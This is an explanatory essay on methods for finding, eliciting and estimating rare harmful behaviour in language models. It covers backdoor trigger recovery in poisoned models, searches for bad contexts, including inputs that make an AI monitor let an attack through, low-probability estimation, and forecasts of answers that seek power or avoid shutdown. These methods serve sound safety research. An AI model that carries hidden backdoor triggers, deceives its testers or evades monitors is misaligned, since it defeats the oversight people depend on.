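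Irving and his co-authors think this may be easier than ELK because people can check the answer. Nobody can check a reporter's claim about a diamond if the theft fooled every human, but anyone with access to the model can run it on a proposed context and see what it does. If the proposal is wrong, they have wasted only one run. This advantage depends on people recognising bad behaviour when they see it. If the behaviour is too subtle for any reviewer to notice, running the model doesn't help, and people again need the model to tell them what it knows. Irving and his co-authors assume that there is a way to confirm that a context is bad.

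Their problem statement also assumes that an honest model would tell people about B. The search doesn't need this assumption. Anyone can find the refund network's fault by trying all four kinds of request, even though the network has no information about it. But nobody can try every prompt on a language model, and no known shortcut works for all networks.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak accept that a model may find it harder to construct a whole bad context than to know that one exists, as in the login program example. They expect such cases to be a small part of the problem in practice, and think that solving only the others would still remove a lot of risk. One use of the search would be to test an AI monitor that checks another AI's work, by finding an innocent-looking action that would make the monitor let an attack through.

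They suspect that a solution requires looking inside the model. Bloom suggests finding a pattern of activations that brings out the bad behaviour, then searching for natural inputs that produce the same pattern. No such approach worked when they wrote in January 2025.

A commenter on the post doubted that models store a list of situations in which they would behave badly. A model may need to reason for a while before it decides to deceive, like the opportunist that considers seizing power only when it sees the chance. The commenter would instead search for scenarios that the model finds believable, that lead it to reason as it would in a real case, and that end in bad behaviour.

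### A search that always succeeds

Another commenter objected that people can get any language model to output whatever they like if they optimise the input hard enough. A language model converts each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. By the commenter's figures, someone who controls the embedding at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50 percent success rate. Choosing real tokens gives less control but can still work. If every model has bad contexts, even the coding model's honest twin, finding one doesn't show that anything is wrong with the coding model in particular.

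Irving agreed that this was a serious problem. The commenter suggested worrying less about single bad outputs than about chains of them, where each bad step leads to the next, as in a plan to take over. Irving replied that a strong jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, might push even a well-meaning model into such a chain. He asked whether anyone had a good way to define, in terms of inputs, the idea that a model is unlikely to enter such a chain "of its own accord" when nobody is attacking it.

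Another suggestion is to search only plausible text, meaning text to which a language model doesn't assign too low a probability. This would exclude the gibberish that optimisers often produce, but also many planted passwords, since whoever plants a password wants one that nobody will type by accident.

Trying the context on other models might help. If it makes this model plant a bug but doesn't affect a dozen similar models, it probably reveals something specific to this one. But a dozen models trained in the same way could share the same dangerous disposition, so the comparison would show whether a fault is unusual without showing how serious it is.

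Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss cases that would occur because it searched the wrong sort of input or got stuck. A search that finds no examples of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model will not show it.

### Why a trained response doesn't teach its cause

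*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines searching with asking. In its scenario, a company has finetuned a model on data poisoned by an attacker. The company has an idea of what the backdoor does but doesn't know what triggers it, and wants the model to name the trigger.

Finetuning on a poisoned example lowers the loss

−log p(response | request + trigger),

so it makes the bad response more likely after the trigger. To name the trigger, the model needs a high value for a different quantity, the probability of writing the trigger when someone asks what causes the response. Bayes' theorem connects the two, because a trigger is a likelier cause if it makes the response more probable. But to use the theorem the model would have to consider candidate triggers and work out its response to each, and nothing in the finetuning rewards that. People have a milder version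 of the same trouble. A student who always sees the French side of a flash card first may recognise a French word at once and fail to recall it from the English.

A common remedy is to add a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model sees a response and has to supply the request that led to it. The company can do this without knowing which examples are poisoned.

Shen and colleagues scored a model's best guess by its overlap with the real trigger, dividing what the two have in common by everything that appears in either. If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the guess is "year: 2024", the overlap, counted in words, is 2/3. They first tested two models, with up to 200 guesses for each question. Both scored 0 after ordinary finetuning, and adding reversed examples raised their scores to only 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier work had reported better results from reversed examples,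 but with larger models and simpler backdoors.

They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it correct ones. In each round:

1. The researchers explained to the model what a backdoor is, showed it a request without the trigger, and asked it to reason about itself and propose one trigger.
2. They attached the proposal to ten other requests and gave these to a frozen copy of the model, taken from before the reinforcement learning.
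3. Another AI model judged how many of the ten responses were bad. The reward was higher if more of them were bad and if the proposal was short.

If S is the share of bad responses and K is a score for shortness, both between 0 and 1, the reward is (S + S × K)/2. A very short proposal (K = 1) that worked nine times out of ten would get 0.9, and a longer one (K = 0.5) with the same success rate would get 0.675. A proposal that never worked would get 0, however short it was.

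After this training, the scores on five different backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, with only five guesses allowed. For four of the five, the reward rose suddenly during training rather than steadily. The results also helped weaken a backdoor in a model that obeyed harmful requests containing the word "SUDO" 79 percent of the time. Retraining the model to refuse when it saw the proposed triggers cut this to about 5 percent.

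### Introspection or experiment?

In Shen and colleagues' setup, the model received feedback during training on how well its guesses worked, with roughly 8,000 guesses tested ten times each. An outsider with no access to the model's internals could also have made guesses, run the model on them and learned from the results. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe this as the model becoming aware of its backdoor.

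The reward also didn't depend on whether a proposal was the trigger that the attacker had planted. The model with a coding backdoor found many natural phrases that made it write insecure code, and it was rewarded for these too. Another backdoor's trigger was a character repeated ten times, but the model settled on five repetitions, which worked just as well. These discoveries are useful to a company that wants to know what triggers bad behaviour in its model, but they are poor evidence of introspection, because a model that was remembering its training would have less reason to propose them.

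Two details suggest that the model did contribute something. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the reversed examples, even though the same rewards were available. In another run, where the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", the researchers removed a component that stored and reused promising guesses. Training then stalled, but the model still proposed the correct trigger 13 times, which would not happen by chance. Most likely, the reversed examples had taught the model to write the trigger sometimes, and the experiments made it possible to pick the trigger out from the other things the model might write.

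So the guess seems to have come from the weights, and the test runs showed that it was right. A good control would be to give the same rewards to a model that had never seen the poisoned data. That model might well find "SUDO", a familiar computing command, but it would be very unlikely to find "ILoveAppleJuice".

After training, the model can name the trigger without any more tests, so it now represents the disposition even if it didn't before. It is like the refund system after the engineers have recorded the fault in a table. But reversed examples can teach a model only about triggers in its training data, and the coding model never saw an unobserved task in training. The researchers also acknowledge that they had to know what sort of bad behaviour to reward.

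### Estimating how likely the behaviour is

ARC's work on low probability estimation doesn't need the model to know anything about itself, and some of its methods don't need to find the input either. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the task of estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Let D be a specified distribution of inputs, M(x) the model's output on input x, and C a test that gives 1 if the output is bad. Running the model on random inputs from D can find the bad behaviour if it is common enough. But if only one input in 10 million produces it, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including such an input.

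The login program shows why an estimate can be possible when a search isn't. Nobody can find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard one-way function, give a particular output. But Wu and Hilton point out that we can easily estimate how often random inputs would give that output by treating the function's outputs as random. There are 2^256 possible outputs, so the estimate is about one in 2^256.

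One group of methods, called importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a certain phrase appears in one request in a million, and the model misbehaves on 40 percent of requests that contain it. Researchers write 1,000 requests and put the phrase in half of them, and 200 lead to misbehaviour. They made the phrase 500,000 times as common as it really is, so each of the 200 cases counts as only 1/500,000 of a case. The estimate is

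200 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000004,

or four in 10 million, which is correct. The catch is that the researchers need some way of discovering inputs like these, so they face the same search problem as before.

The other group of methods extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton's best method of this type splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n runs into n² artificial ones. In the refund network, it would find the fault by combining a large weekday request with a small weekend one. If one request in 1,000 is large and one in 1,000 arrives at a weekend, the estimated probability is one in a million. This assumes that the two are independent, so the estimate is too low if customers tend to save their large requests for the weekend.

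The gain grows quickly with more conditions. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10^−18, so measuring it directly by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it decides that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a clever model might notice that the details don't fit together. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and hope that a few of the many versions would convince the model. An algorithm that examined the network might then find, say, three neurons that each check one detail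 and lead to disaster if they all fire together. The algorithm could detect the danger without anyone having written a convincing newspaper.

A member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability on a made-up distribution D should tell us about the inputs the model will really meet. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers also have to imagine plausible situations. That is true, but the estimate is still only as good as the choice of D. If D is too narrow, it may leave out the dangerous situation. If it is very wide, some inputs may cause bad outputs by accident, which is the jailbreak problem again. Wu and Hilton recommend defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could never cause one by accident.

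### How well the estimates work

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on language models with one, two and four layers. For the "bad" output, they chose a token that the model would produce next on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found the true probabilities by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

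In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and found that the importance sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that made the model produce them. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. It starts with simulated activations and keeps those that bring the chosen token closer to being the model's top choice. It then makes varied copies of these, keeps the ones that come closer still, and repeats the process. If it keeps a tenth at each of seven steps, the estimate is 0.1^7, or one in 10 million. Its estimates were less biased overall, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low because the simulated activations didn't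 match the real ones.

Parulekar and Liu's method generally did better than the older method when guessing too high and guessing too low were about equally bad. The older method did better when guessing too low was much worse, because it mostly guessed too high. Someone checking for catastrophic behaviour may therefore reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's most recent method. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks made of layers of units. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description, without running the model.

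Suppose a unit computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We can therefore calculate that z is above 3 about 0.13 percent of the time without trying any inputs. In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and the method tracks the most important departures from it.

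For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Its typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, where random sampling would usually produce no examples. It still beat the other methods on events almost 100 times rarer.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge, because training can make unusual departures from the bell curve important, and the method couldn't identify which ones to track. Even tiny trained networks are difficult. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random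 sampling with this kind of reasoning.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch a deceptive model during training, even if it behaved well on every training input. People might not understand the calculation, though, because ARC expects that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

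### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues take a more practical approach that already works on large models. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Even if none of the thousand produces a bad answer, some will have come closer to producing one than others. The researchers measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour. They can often calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model's output probabilities, even when it is far too small for the answer to appear in a sample.

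They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, they assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c/n^b,

where c and b are numbers that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the made-up example below, −ln Q(n) halves whenever n grows tenfold. The company has measured the top two rows and uses them to forecast the others.

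| Prompts | −ln Q(n) | Chance of a bad answer from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | About 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | About 1 in 7 |

A company that tested only 1,000 prompts would probably never see a bad answer, but the forecast would give it good reason to expect one after release.

The researchers used this method to forecast whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

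They also tested whether instructions for different jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, would lead a model to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no instruction in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a company would most need a forecast. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act.

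Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of compute when many different answers would count as bad. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the compute needed. The method samples from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

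Their results also show how much a single test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Innocuous changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even so, Angell and colleagues could use their estimates for one set of requests to predict the risk from others.

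These forecasts assume that later prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes. The forecasts also depend on risk rising smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. A model that misbehaves only when given a password may be equally far from misbehaving on every ordinary prompt, in which case even a million prompts without the password would give no hint of what the model does with it.
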